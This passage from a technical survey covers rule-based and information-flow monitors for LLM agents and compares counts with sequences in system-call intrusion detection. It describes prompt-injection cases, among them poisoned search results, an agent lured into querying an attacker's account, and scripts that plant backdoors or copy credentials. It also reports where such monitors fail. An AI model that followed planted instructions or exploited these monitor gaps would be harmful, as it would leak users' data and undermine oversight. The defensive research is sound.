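It permits a deployment only if there has been a review and no edit since. A monitor doesn't have to reread the log to check this. "p since q" holds at step i if q holds at that step, or if p holds there and "p since q" held one step earlier:

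$$(p\ \mathbf{S}\ q)_i = q_i \lor \big(p_i \land (p\ \mathbf{S}\ q)_{i-1}\big)$$

The monitor therefore stores one bit, the previous value. For "edit, review, deploy" the values are false, true, true, and for "review, edit, deploy" they are true, false, false. This bit is the opposite of the "changed since review" bit, except that it also blocks deployment when there has been no review.

Bauer and colleagues also added a way to count how often something has been true. They designed the language for online trading, and one of their rules accepts a seller only if at most a quarter of past transactions drew negative feedback. In the same notation, the payment rule is

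$$\text{pay} \rightarrow \mathbf{N}x\!:\!\text{approve}.\ \ \mathbf{N}y\!:\!\text{pay}.\ \ y \le x$$

Here x is the number of approvals so far, and y is the number of payments so far, including the current one. A single language can thus express limits on totals, rules about order, and mixtures of the two. For a fixed rule, the time to check a log grows at most polynomially with the log's length.

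Logs often lack the details a rule needs, for example when a company records event types but not their arguments. Bauer and colleagues treat a missing value as an unknown and define two verdicts. A log potentially satisfies a rule if some value of the unknown would satisfy it, and adheres to the rule if every value would. If the log omits the amount of a payment, it potentially satisfies "no payment over €500" but doesn't adhere to it. The company then has to decide whether such a log should raise an alarm.

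Commercial products now include such languages. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that Dogwood adds conditions on the session's earlier events to Cedar, an existing rule language that considers only the current request. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer money to an account only if it looked up that account's balance in the past hour ("formerly within 1h"). If the lookup tool accepts any account number, a manipulated agent could satisfy the rule by looking up the attacker's account first. According to InfoQ, evaluating conditions on earlier events can take longer as the log grows, and AWS's tools for formally analysing Cedar rules don't work on the temporal conditions.

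### Rule systems built for agents

A rule about the order of actions usually has to state what the earlier and later actions have in common. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail test in which a customer asks to return a camera. The shop's rules require the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that checks an agent's output against written policies, looked up the customer's order and disclosed its details without first confirming the customer's identity.

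The paper's own system, Agent-C, has a "Before" rule for such cases. The rule requires an identity check before a lookup, and also requires that the check succeeded and that the order belongs to the person identified. Without the last condition, a customer could confirm one identity and then ask about someone else's order.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, apply the same idea to business travel. A company manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking, which they write as

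$$\neg\,\text{book}(x, y)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{check}(x, y)$$

The operator W ("weak until") forbids booking from x to y until the agent has checked that route, and forbids it for the whole run if the agent never does. The monitor tracks each route separately, so checking Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The manual also forbids flights under 500 km, and a monitor that ignored the arguments x and y would block all flights after one short trip.

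An agent can follow this rule by checking the distance and then stopping. Anand and colleagues found that agents often never booked anything. A live monitor can treat the agent's announcement that it has finished as an action and block it until the agent has done everything required. This turns the requirement to book into a prohibition, "don't finish before booking", which is prefix-closed. Blocking the announcement doesn't help if the run crashes or reaches its time limit.

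*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task's permitted tool calls as a pattern, which reduces the false alarms caused by too strict an order. A language model writes the pattern from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. The pattern can require one action before another, allow repetition or offer alternatives. It can also "shuffle" two subtasks, so that their steps can interleave while each subtask keeps its own order. The hospital agent could consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, as long as it read the relevant notes before each consultation. The monitor allows a call if the logged calls, followed by the new one, form the beginning of a permitted run. *Trident* (2026) writes agents' rules as automata that can also store values, and it likewise permits every beginning of an allowed run, even if the agent has not finished the task.

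A monitor also needs resets to handle file copying. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor must allow the first upload and block the second. To do this, it keeps a sensitivity label for each file and, when a file is copied, gives the destination the source's label. This is a simple form of information-flow tracking.

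A live set of past copies would not always be enough here. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies the temporary file to the report, the report contains confidential data. If the agent makes the same copies in the opposite order, the report contains only what was previously in the temporary file. Both runs produce the same set and counts before the upload, but the report's label differs.

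Sistla and colleagues tested the monitor on recorded runs of coding agents. It blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. A language-model monitor given the same rules as text caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and blocked 3.5% of the harmless ones. The first monitor's perfect score may be inflated because the researchers refined their rules on benchmark runs. The score also excludes runs that the system couldn't model. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by reading the content. For example, an agent that writes a harmful change into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about files or network connections.

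Kamath and colleagues report similarly large gains. Agents based on open-weight models followed the shop and airline rules 37.8% of the time on average without a guardrail, 73.8% with DynaGuard and 100% with Agent-C. The perfect score is expected, since Agent-C rejects every call that breaks its formal rules. The agents also completed more tasks in most tests, which is more informative. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. Neither result shows how much checking order contributed, because some of the rules concern other things, such as refunding only to the original payment method or a gift card.

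All these systems assume that the log has one order. When several agents work in parallel, one agent may be unable to tell whether another has already acted. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) therefore applies past-time operators only to events in the visible history of the agent making the choice. An approval elsewhere in the system doesn't count until information about it reaches the agent that pays.

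### Rules on combinations of permissions

A simpler approach restricts what an agent can do during a whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in an email or a webpage. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, for instance by approving its actions, or the company must use another reliable check.

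The rule is a case of one-out-of-k authorization, with the three pairs of properties as the profiles. It therefore doesn't depend on order, so a monitor could check from totals alone whether a run had used all three properties. But order matters to the attack the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose a run contains one untrusted read, one private read and one outside message. For hidden instructions to make the agent send out the private data, the message must come last. It does in two of the six possible orders, but the rule requires supervision for all six.

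The reason for that caution is that companies choose permissions before the run, when they don't know which order the agent will follow, and a long run is likely to repeat each action. Meta nevertheless allows one exception based on order. An agent may start with internet access and later switch to internal systems, as long as it loses the ability to communicate when it switches and can't switch back.

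*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) proposed a more gradual version of this switch for programs that mix trusted and untrusted code. Each piece of code has a fixed set of rights, and at any moment the program has only the rights shared by all the code that has run so far. A trusted library could delete a file before calling an untrusted function but not afterwards. Trusted code can explicitly restore rights, up to its own fixed set, which has the same effect as a review clearing earlier edits. The order in which the code ran affects the final rights only if trusted code restores some, in which case they depend on whether the untrusted code ran before or after the restoration.

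A company can also set a separate list of permitted tools for each task. Tiffany and colleagues compared such lists, which ignore order, with their own patterns. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the rules still left a way to achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office tasks, the lists ruled out 83–87% of attacks and the patterns 93–95%. On Toolathlon, where the tasks are longer and the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, the lists ruled out 32% and the patterns 65%.

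Order accounts for only part of the difference. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the pattern blocks the agent from paying before it reads the invoices, paying another company, or paying an invented amount. Only the first of these restrictions depends on order. Most of the attacks that were still possible depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a file the agent was supposed to write.

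The lists also forbade too much. In one task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email. The list of tools left out sending email as too risky, so the agent couldn't send a reply that the to-do list called for, and the task failed. The pattern allowed only a reply to the sender. But patterns also forbid too much when the language model guesses wrongly about the data. One rejected a booking because it required the name "London Luxury Hotel" and the database had "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, patterns blocked an action in 20 tasks, and 11 of those tasks failed.

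Even correctly enforced rules can forbid harmless actions and allow harmful ones. The ban on outside email after reading a customer file would stop the office agent from telling the customer about the duplicate payment, because the agent has to read the file to find the address. The ban would also not stop the agent from sending the file's contents out through other channels.

| Rule | Harmless action it forbids | Harmful action it allows |
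|---|---|---|
| At most two of Meta's three properties per session | Sending a routine message before opening any private file, in a session that uses all three without supervision | Paying without approval, if all the agent's inputs are trustworthy |
| No outside email after reading a customer file | Telling the customer about the duplicate payment | Entering the customer's bank details in a web form |
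| At least one approval before any payment | A payment that a standing permission already covers | Ten payments after a single approval |
| No deployment if the code has changed since its last review | Deploying after correcting a typing error in a comment | Deploying harmful code that the reviewer overlooked |

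## Telling order apart from data flow and cause

The ban on outside email after reading a customer file is a rule about order, but its purpose is to keep customers' details inside the company. An email sent after the read doesn't leak those details if it contains nothing from the file. The harm comes from data flow, in which information from one action's result passes into a later action, and order is only a rough sign of it.

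### Four runs with the same two actions

Suppose the office agent reads customer 4471's file once and emails a courier company once. The email should say only that a parcel is ready. If the agent sends the email before it reads the file, the email can't contain anything from that read. It could still contain the customer's bank details if the agent saved them in its memory during an earlier run and its software loaded that memory without a log entry.

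| Order | Bank details in the email? | Count-based monitor | Rule "no outside email after the read" | Exact data-flow tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, then email | Yes | Same verdict for all four | Flags it, correctly | Flags it, correctly |
| Read, then email | No | Same verdict for all four | Flags it, wrongly | Allows it, correctly |
| Email, then read | No | Same verdict for all four | Allows it, correctly | Allows it, correctly |
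| Email, then read | Yes, from memory | Same verdict for all four | Misses the leak | Flags it, if labels persist in memory |

A count-based monitor classifies two of the four runs correctly, whether it flags them all or allows them all. The order rule also classifies two correctly. It beats counting only if agents that read the file first are more likely to leak than agents that read it afterwards. That may not be true in an office where the agent opens a customer file in nearly every run just to find an address.

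### How labels follow data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts what a program may do with labelled data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. Its basic form works in five steps:

1. A tool returns a result with a label. The label lists who may read the data and states whether the data comes from a trusted source.
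2. The agent's software adds the result to the context, the text that the language model receives. The context's readers are now only the people who may read everything in it, and the context is untrusted if any part of it is.
3. Whatever the model produces next, including the arguments of a tool call, takes the context's label.
4. Before the call runs, the software checks the label. An email may go only to permitted readers, and a consequential action such as a payment needs a trusted context.
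5. The call's result takes a label that combines the labels of the call and of any data the tool read.

Let the permitted readers of customer 4471's file be the staff and that customer. After reading it, the agent may tell the customer about the duplicate payment, which the simple order rule would forbid, but it may not write to the courier. If it then opens customer 5120's file, the context's readers become

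$$\{\text{staff}, 4471\} \cap \{\text{staff}, 5120\} = \{\text{staff}\}$$

The agent can now write to neither customer, even about that customer's own invoice.

The software also blocks a harmless email to the courier, because it assumes that everything in the context reaches everything the model writes. For this email, such coarse tracking gives the same result as the order rule. In ordinary software, an analyst can read the code to find out which inputs affect an output, but no such code exists for a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore concludes that developers can currently only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. Eventually every piece of data carries every label and the labels become useless, which researchers call label explosion or label creep.

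### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
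| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent. With checks, none did against either agent, but the basic agent completed far fewer workspace, banking and Slack tasks.

The full version of FIDES avoids some of these losses by hiding data from the model. It stores an untrusted result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, so the agent can forward three emails to a colleague without the model reading them. If the agent needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, a second model without tool access can read the email and answer only yes or no. A one-bit answer is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

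Some of the remaining failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But better models can't remove the conflict in tasks where untrusted text has to determine what the agent does.

The guarantee covers copied data, but the order of tool calls can also reveal information, as Costa and colleagues point out. If the office agent emails overdue customers before the others, anyone who can observe the order may work out who owes money, even if no email mentions a debt. Preventing all such leaks would essentially mean forbidding publicly visible actions after any private read. *SPA* (2026) handles these leaks more selectively by checking a plan with explicit conditions and loops. Every step inside "if the customer is overdue" inherits the restrictions on the data that decided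 the condition.

### Limiting the spread of labels

One way to limit label creep is to divide the work among agents, so that a label one agent acquires doesn't reach the rest. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls, distributed the calls among agents, and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or were made by an agent that had already received some. Because the order of calls can affect how labels spread, they sampled up to 10,000 valid orderings per task.

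With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents lowered it. Adding agents also lowered it, but created more connections to monitor. Labels still spread in the best layout because they followed the data that the task needed, and the simulation had no way to remove them.

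Another way is to estimate which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined language-model calls in programs from 2,103 families of public code repositories and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. This share is small for one call, but an unnecessary label also passes to every later step that uses the output.

Their tool measures attention, which most language models use to move information from one part of the text to another. A model can attend to text without using it, so a classifier trained on annotated examples estimates which inputs mattered. A faint signal doesn't prove that an input was unused, so the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep the expected share of missed flows below a chosen limit. On AgentDojo runs by an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, the tool removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels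 and missed 3.9% of the real flows. A policy using the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack calls.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labeling outputs with how much information they carry about each input, and asking for human approval where a strict label would block legitimate work. Tracking data flow can also slow agents down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports substantial delays for methods that run the model several times or replace data with variables.

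### Checking whether data reached the action

A monitor that works after the run can compare the data with the action directly. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) describes one such monitor, NeuroTaint. It builds a provenance graph, in which each tool call is a point and labelled arrows show where data came from and where it went. The graph persists between sessions, so the monitor can trace the bank details in the courier email to a file that the agent read days earlier.

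An arrow alone doesn't trigger an alarm. NeuroTaint also searches the later action for an exact marker or text copied from the source, then for a passage with a similar meaning. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral.

That last question concerns cause. In one test scenario, a poisoned search result contains an instruction for the agent to send its research to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent complies, but what it sends need not include anything from the poisoned result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as from content.

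Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which had a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. They compared it with a FIDES-style monitor, which treats a path from source to action as strong evidence of a flow.

| Monitor | Flagged, of 200 scenarios with a flow | Flagged, of 200 without |
|---|---|---|
| Path from source to action | 108 | 106 |
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |

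The path-based monitor was barely better than guessing. It raised no alarms for four of the 20 agent frameworks, but on the other 16 it flagged about two thirds of both groups. The researchers designed many of the scenarios without a flow to include both a source and a sensitive action, so the result shows that a path is weak evidence in such cases, but not how common those cases are in real work.

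NeuroTaint's test of cause is also limited because it relies on a language model's prediction of what the agent would have done, without rerunning the agent to check. The test neutralizes only one source at a time, so if the bank details appear in both the customer file and an invoice, neutralizing either one may not change the predicted action. Xu and colleagues measured this problem for a different test, which removes an input and checks how the model's output changes. When they added two more copies of the relevant text, the test's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.69, while that of their attention-based tool stayed at 0.99 or above.

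### When the order of lines is accidental

A log lists its entries one after another even when the actions ran at the same time. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) found that LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, could carry out the effects of tool calls in a different order from the one the model requested. If the office agent requests a customer file, an invoice and a payment history at once, the log could list them in any of six orders, depending only on how quickly each system responds.

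The problem is much worse with several agents. Two agents that each take six steps without communicating can produce 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 different merged logs, all with the same count vector. A monitor that learned which events normally follow each other could raise an alarm because one agent's payment happened to be logged next to the other's file deletion.

Computer scientists therefore use a narrower relation, called happened-before. One event happened before another if the same agent did both in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt, or if a chain of such links connects them. This is a partial order because it leaves some pairs of events unordered. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, treats the recorded sequence as one of the orders that the dependencies allow.

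Vector clocks make this relation checkable. Each agent keeps a list of how many events it knows of from every agent, including itself, and attaches the list to its messages. Take a payments agent and an approvals agent, in that order:

| Event | Clock if the message arrives first | Clock if the payment goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals agent approves | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Approvals agent sends the approval | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
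| Payments agent receives it | [1, 2] | [2, 2] |
| Payments agent pays | [2, 2] | [1, 0] |

One event happened before another if none of its numbers is larger than the other event's corresponding number and at least one is smaller. If the message arrives before the payment, the approval's [0, 1] comes before the payment's [2, 2], so the payments agent could have known of the approval. If the agent pays first, the approval is still [0, 1] but the payment is [1, 0], and neither comes before the other. A log sorted by time might still list the approval above the payment, and a monitor that relied on the order of the lines would wrongly report that the agent had waited for approval.

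The opposite error is also possible. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* gives an example in which a testing agent reports that some code has passed, and a second agent merges it. A later test has already failed by then, but the message reporting the failure has not yet arrived. A monitor that sorts events by sending time would block the merge, while one based on happened-before would allow it. Time order is more useful for finding faulty code after the run, but happened-before is fairer for judging whether the merging agent broke its rules.

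The order of some actions matters when agents work in parallel. In a scenario that Khan constructed, which involves no attacker, a travel agent reads a trip date of 14 June, the user changes it to 21 June, and the agent then books the 14th. If the user had changed the date before the agent read it, the booking would be right, but the log would contain the same three actions, so counting actions would not reveal the mistake.

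A monitor can't tell from the sequence of log lines alone which ordering matters and which is accidental. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) proposes that each event record which earlier event caused it, so that the log stores cause and time separately. Where logs lack such links, *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) infers them by comparing logs from many successful runs of the same task. If two actions occur in both orders, probably neither depends on the other. But if every agent looks up the invoice before the customer file, the logs alone can't show whether the task requires that order or the agents merely tend to follow it.

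### Actions missing from the log

A script that uploads private keys may leave a single harmless-looking line in the agent's log. AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues built, records what such scripts do. It runs the agent inside a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program the agent starts. Its security rules check for four things: reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unapproved hosts.

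The researchers tested five attacks, each hidden in a script supplied with the agent's instructions for a task. They ran each task five times with an instruction to use the script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. The rules flagged 14 of these 18 runs and raised no alarm in the other 32. Those 32 runs are too few to establish a low false positive rate. In all four missed runs, the script created a backdoor by adding an attacker's address to the settings of a code repository, which the agent had permission to edit. The backdoor would have caused harm only if the agent had later sent code to that address.

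Each rule examines one system call at a time, so neither order nor totals contributed to these detections. The fuller record made them possible, but the researchers didn't apply similar rules to the agent's own log, so the test doesn't measure how much the fuller record improved detection.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions covering 17 kinds of threat and ran each session in its own container, an isolated environment for running programs. For every session they kept the application record (the user's request, the list of available tools and the agent's transcript) and a trace of about 3,500 system calls and related events. They tested ten monitors on the application record alone, the trace alone, and both together. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the twelve types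 of attack, all of which the monitors could learn from in training.

| Attack | Application record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning an audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Planting instructions in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

Copying credentials into a log is almost invisible in the transcript, because neither the read nor the write appears there. Instructions planted in retrieved text change what the agent writes but leave little trace in system calls. The audit-log result is based on only 11 harmful sessions.

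The system-call figures may overstate how well the method works. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the recorded evidence matched a set pattern, and some patterns used system calls, such as opening a credentials file and then sending data to a fake server. A monitor that receives system calls therefore has some of the same evidence that was used to decide whether an attack succeeded.

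On types of attack absent from training, XGBoost, a standard classifier, scored 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.850 with both records. A small language model that the researchers trained on summaries of the system calls scored highest, at 0.922.

XGBoost received mostly counts, rates and ratios, so a monitor can gain a lot from a fuller log even if it ignores order. Models that processed the raw stream of system calls did worse, but they included variants of the Set Transformer, which ignores order by default, so their results don't show that order was useless.

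Such counts can depend heavily on the agent's software. When King and colleagues tested one classifier on a different agent program, its score fell to 0.662. The classifier had relied on the number of temporary files, which the original program created in every session but the new one often didn't.

System calls also don't show how data flows through a program. A program that opens a private key and then connects to a server may be stealing the key, but an ordinary remote login does the same two things in the same order. Bühler and colleagues describe another system, SkillDetonate, which replaces the contents of sensitive files with markers and reports a leak only if data derived from a marker goes to an untrusted host.

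## Counts and sequences in system-call intrusion detection

The longest-running comparison of counts and sequences comes from system-call logs. A trace is the log of one process (a running program) and lists its system calls in order from start to finish. Most data sets keep only the names of the calls, so a trace resembles an agent's log that has event types but no arguments. The early experiments used programs and attacks from the 1990s, so their scores are outdated, but the reasons counts or sequences did better apply to other logs too.

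### Detecting sequences absent from normal traces

In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues at the University of New Mexico proposed learning a program's normal behaviour from short stretches of its system-call traces. Their first method used lookahead pairs. For each system call, the detector lists which calls have appeared one place later, two places later, and so on up to a fixed distance. It then checks new traces for pairs that aren't on the list.

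Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced the pairs with exact sequences of a fixed length. This method became known as stide (sequence time-delay embedding). It works in three steps:

1. Slide a window of k calls along the normal traces, one call at a time, and store every distinct sequence.
2. Slide the same window along a new trace and look up each sequence in the stored list.
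3. Count the mismatches, which are the sequences missing from the list. Many mismatches suggest an intrusion.

The paper's example is the trace "open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap", where mmap places a file in memory. The trace has five windows of three consecutive calls. The first and last are identical, so the list holds four distinct sequences. The table shows the effect of swapping the fourth and fifth calls.

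| Window | Normal trace | After the swap | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | Yes |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, open | No |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, open, mmap | No |
| 4 | mmap, open, read | open, mmap, read | No |
| 5 | open, read, mmap | mmap, read, mmap | No |

Four of the five windows do not match, even though both traces contain two opens, two reads and three mmaps. Comparing lookahead pairs up to two places apart would also detect the swap, because six of the new trace's eleven pairs are missing from the normal trace.

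Exact sequences are stricter than pairs. Suppose normal traces contain the sequences abd, ebc and afc, but never abc. A detector that uses pairs accepts abc, because b has followed a, c has followed b, and c has come two places after a. Stide, which compares exact sequences, reports a mismatch.

Stide doesn't store how often each sequence occurs. A program that repeats "open, read, mmap, mmap" a thousand times produces no mismatches, because every window is on stide's list of normal sequences. A monitor of this kind could miss an agent that opens 900 customer files in the usual way, but a simple count of opened files would reveal it.

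The method depends on programs being repetitive. With 40 kinds of call there are about 10¹⁶ possible sequences of ten, but the list that Hofmeyr and colleagues built for sendmail, a mail program, held only 1,318. They intended the list to cover only normal behaviour. A process that runs out of disk space may take a legitimate but unusual path, and they wanted the detector to flag that too.

### The 1999 comparison of sequence methods

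In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter tested whether more powerful models would do better than stide. Their data sets contained 92,625 normal traces with about 91 million calls.

| Program | Purpose | Attack | Attack traces | Normal traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lpr, at two universities | Printing | Misuse of file links | 1,001 at each | 2,703 and 4,298 |
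| named | Looking up internet addresses | Memory overflow | 2 | 27 |
| xlock | Locking the screen | Memory overflow | 2 | 72 |
| login | Logging users in | Altered program with a back door | 9 | 12 |
| ps | Listing processes | Altered program with a back door | 26 | 24 |
| inetd | Starting network services | Using up network connections | 31 | 3 |
| stide | Analysing traces | Using up memory | 105 | 13,726 |
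| sendmail | Delivering mail | None | 0 | 71,760 |

They compared stide with three other methods. A variant called t-stide also treats a sequence as a mismatch if it makes up less than 0.001% of the training data. RIPPER learns rules that predict the last call in a window from the earlier ones. A hidden Markov model represents the program as moving between hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state. It flags individual improbable calls, while the other methods raise an alarm when enough of the last 20 windows are mismatches.

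At the chosen thresholds, stide, t-stide and the hidden Markov models each detected 96.9% of intrusions on average, missing only two traces of the altered login program. RIPPER detected 95.3%. T-stide consistently had more false positives than the others, and none of the other three was best on every program. The hidden Markov models were the most accurate on average, but training one on the largest data set took about two months, while each of the other methods took a few hours. Warrender and colleagues concluded that weaker methods were probably sufficient. False positive rates varied more between programs than between methods, and the researchers thought the choice of what to record was more important than how to analyse it.

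The detection rate is a share of attacks, while the false positive rate is a share of individual windows or calls. One alarm anywhere in an attack counted as detecting it, and for lpr all 1,001 print jobs counted as one attack. Since a trace often has about a thousand calls, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean roughly one false alarm per normal trace.

All four methods used order, so the experiment doesn't show that order helped. Warrender and colleagues did consider describing each trace by how often every n-gram occurs, as others had done with text documents, but they rejected the idea without testing it. They gave three reasons:

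- The totals aren't complete until the program ends, so the detector can't work during the run.
- There are too many possible n-grams to list, and those in the normal traces may not cover all normal behaviour.
- The technique had sorted documents only into broad groups, so it might not be precise enough to separate normal and intrusive traces of one program.

These objections are weaker when applied to counting single calls. Most of the programs used only about 40 kinds of call, so the list would be short, and a live detector could keep running totals. Experiments were needed to test whether such counts would be precise enough.

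The poor results of t-stide don't settle whether frequencies help detect intrusions either. In the long xlock trace, the same five calls repeat over and over, so other normal sequences make up a tiny share of the total and t-stide treats them as suspicious. This is a good reason not to treat every rare sequence as an attack, but a detector can instead compare the whole frequency profile of a new trace with the profiles of normal ones.

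### Detectors that count calls

Liao and Vemuri (2002), in *Using Text Categorization Techniques for Intrusion Detection*, built a detector of that kind. They treated a trace as a document and each call as a word. The detector counts the calls in a trace, gives more weight to calls that are rare across the training data, and measures how similar the resulting vector x is to the vector y of each normal trace:

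$$\text{similarity}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

If the new trace contains a kind of call that never occurred in training, the detector flags it immediately. If the new trace has a similarity of 1 to any normal trace, the detector accepts it. Otherwise, the detector averages the similarities of the k most similar normal traces and flags the new trace if the average falls below a threshold.

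The next table applies the formula, without the extra weights, to Hofmeyr and colleagues' short trace, using that trace as the only normal example.

| New trace | Opens, reads, mmaps | Similarity | Verdict at a threshold of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls swapped | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | Normal |
| Ten times as many of every call | 20, 20, 30 | 1 | Normal |
| Ten times as many reads | 2, 20, 3 | 0.63 | Intrusion |
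| One added call of a new kind | 2, 2, 3 and the new call | Not needed | Intrusion |

As expected, the detector misses the swap. It also misses a tenfold increase in the count of every call, because the formula compares proportions, not totals. A count-based monitor can therefore discard amounts as well as order, depending on how it processes the counts.

Liao and Vemuri used data from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, a US defence research agency, which simulated the network of an Air Force base. They trained the detector on 606 normal processes with 50 kinds of call. They tested it on 35 attacks and on 5,285 normal processes from one simulated day. With k set to 10, it detected 10 of the attacks with no false positives. At a threshold of 0.72, it detected all 35 and wrongly flagged 23 normal processes, or 0.44%.

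This rate looks better than it would per session (one connection between two computers). The day had 412 normal sessions, so the 23 false alarms could have affected up to 5.6% of them. Liao and Vemuri cite a neural network that had learned normal sequences for more than 150 programs and had to flag about 10% of normal sessions to catch every attack. Counts still did better on these figures, but the test sets were different, and Liao and Vemuri consider the two results hard to compare.

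In a further test, the training data also included examples of known attacks. The detector then caught 22 of 24 attacks, including six of eight new ones, with a false positive rate of 0.59%. Both missed attacks repeatedly open connections until the computer can't start another process. Each process matched a normal one exactly, so the harm showed only in the number of processes. A detector that examined the order of calls within each process would probably have missed these attacks too, since each process did something legitimate.

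In *Learning classifiers for misuse and anomaly detection using a bag of system calls representation*, Kang, Fuller and Honavar (2005) represented each trace as a vector of system-call counts, or "bag of system calls", and applied standard machine-learning methods to these vectors. On data from the University of New Mexico and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, this approach often did better than methods that look for sequences absent from normal traces. Part of this advantage may have come from the training data, because a classifier for known attacks can learn from examples of them, while stide learns only from normal traces.

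### Why counts did well

A detector can find attacks from call counts if the attacks change which calls a program makes, or in what proportions. Liao and Vemuri explicitly assume that attacks do this, and that the proportions stay fairly constant when the program runs normally. The attack on inetd in the 1999 data is a plausible example. As the attack used up the network connections, more requests failed and the program repeated them, which would raise the counts of those calls. Such an attack also changes the order of calls, but a detector may not need to use the order.

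Sequences also need more training data, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. The normal data for inetd had 541 calls in three traces. Warrender and colleagues found that stide and RIPPER were slightly more accurate on average with windows of six calls than with windows of ten, even with more training data for the longer windows.

Sequence methods can also raise false alarms at harmless changes of order, as in the case of the hospital agent. Sworna, Mousavi and Babar (2022), in *NLP Methods in Host-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, a review of 65 papers, give the example of a program that works on two files at once. Depending on how the computer schedules the work, its trace may be any of these:

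| Trace | Calls | Mismatches if only the first trace is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, write, open, read, write | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | open, open, read, write, read, write | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | open, open, read, read, write, write | 4 of 4 |

Stide with windows of three raises the alarm for the second and third, although all three are harmless and have the same counts.

Harmless behaviour can also vary in its counts. Traces of lpr differ mainly in the number of read–write pairs, which depends on the length of the document. A very long document therefore changes the proportions of the calls, and Liao and Vemuri's detector might flag the trace as unusual. Stide would accept it, because repeating a familiar pair of calls adds no new sequences once the list contains a few repetitions. The better method for a program therefore depends on whether its normal runs differ more in the counts or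 the order of their calls, as well as on what attacks do.

### Newer data and the preference for n-grams

*Comparison of System Call Representations for Intrusion Detection* (Wunderlich, Ring and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers had come to regard the older data as outdated and too simple. Many later experiments use ADFA-LD, a collection of Linux traces from 2013 intended to replace the DARPA data. On this collection, detectors that used order mostly scored higher than those that used frequencies.

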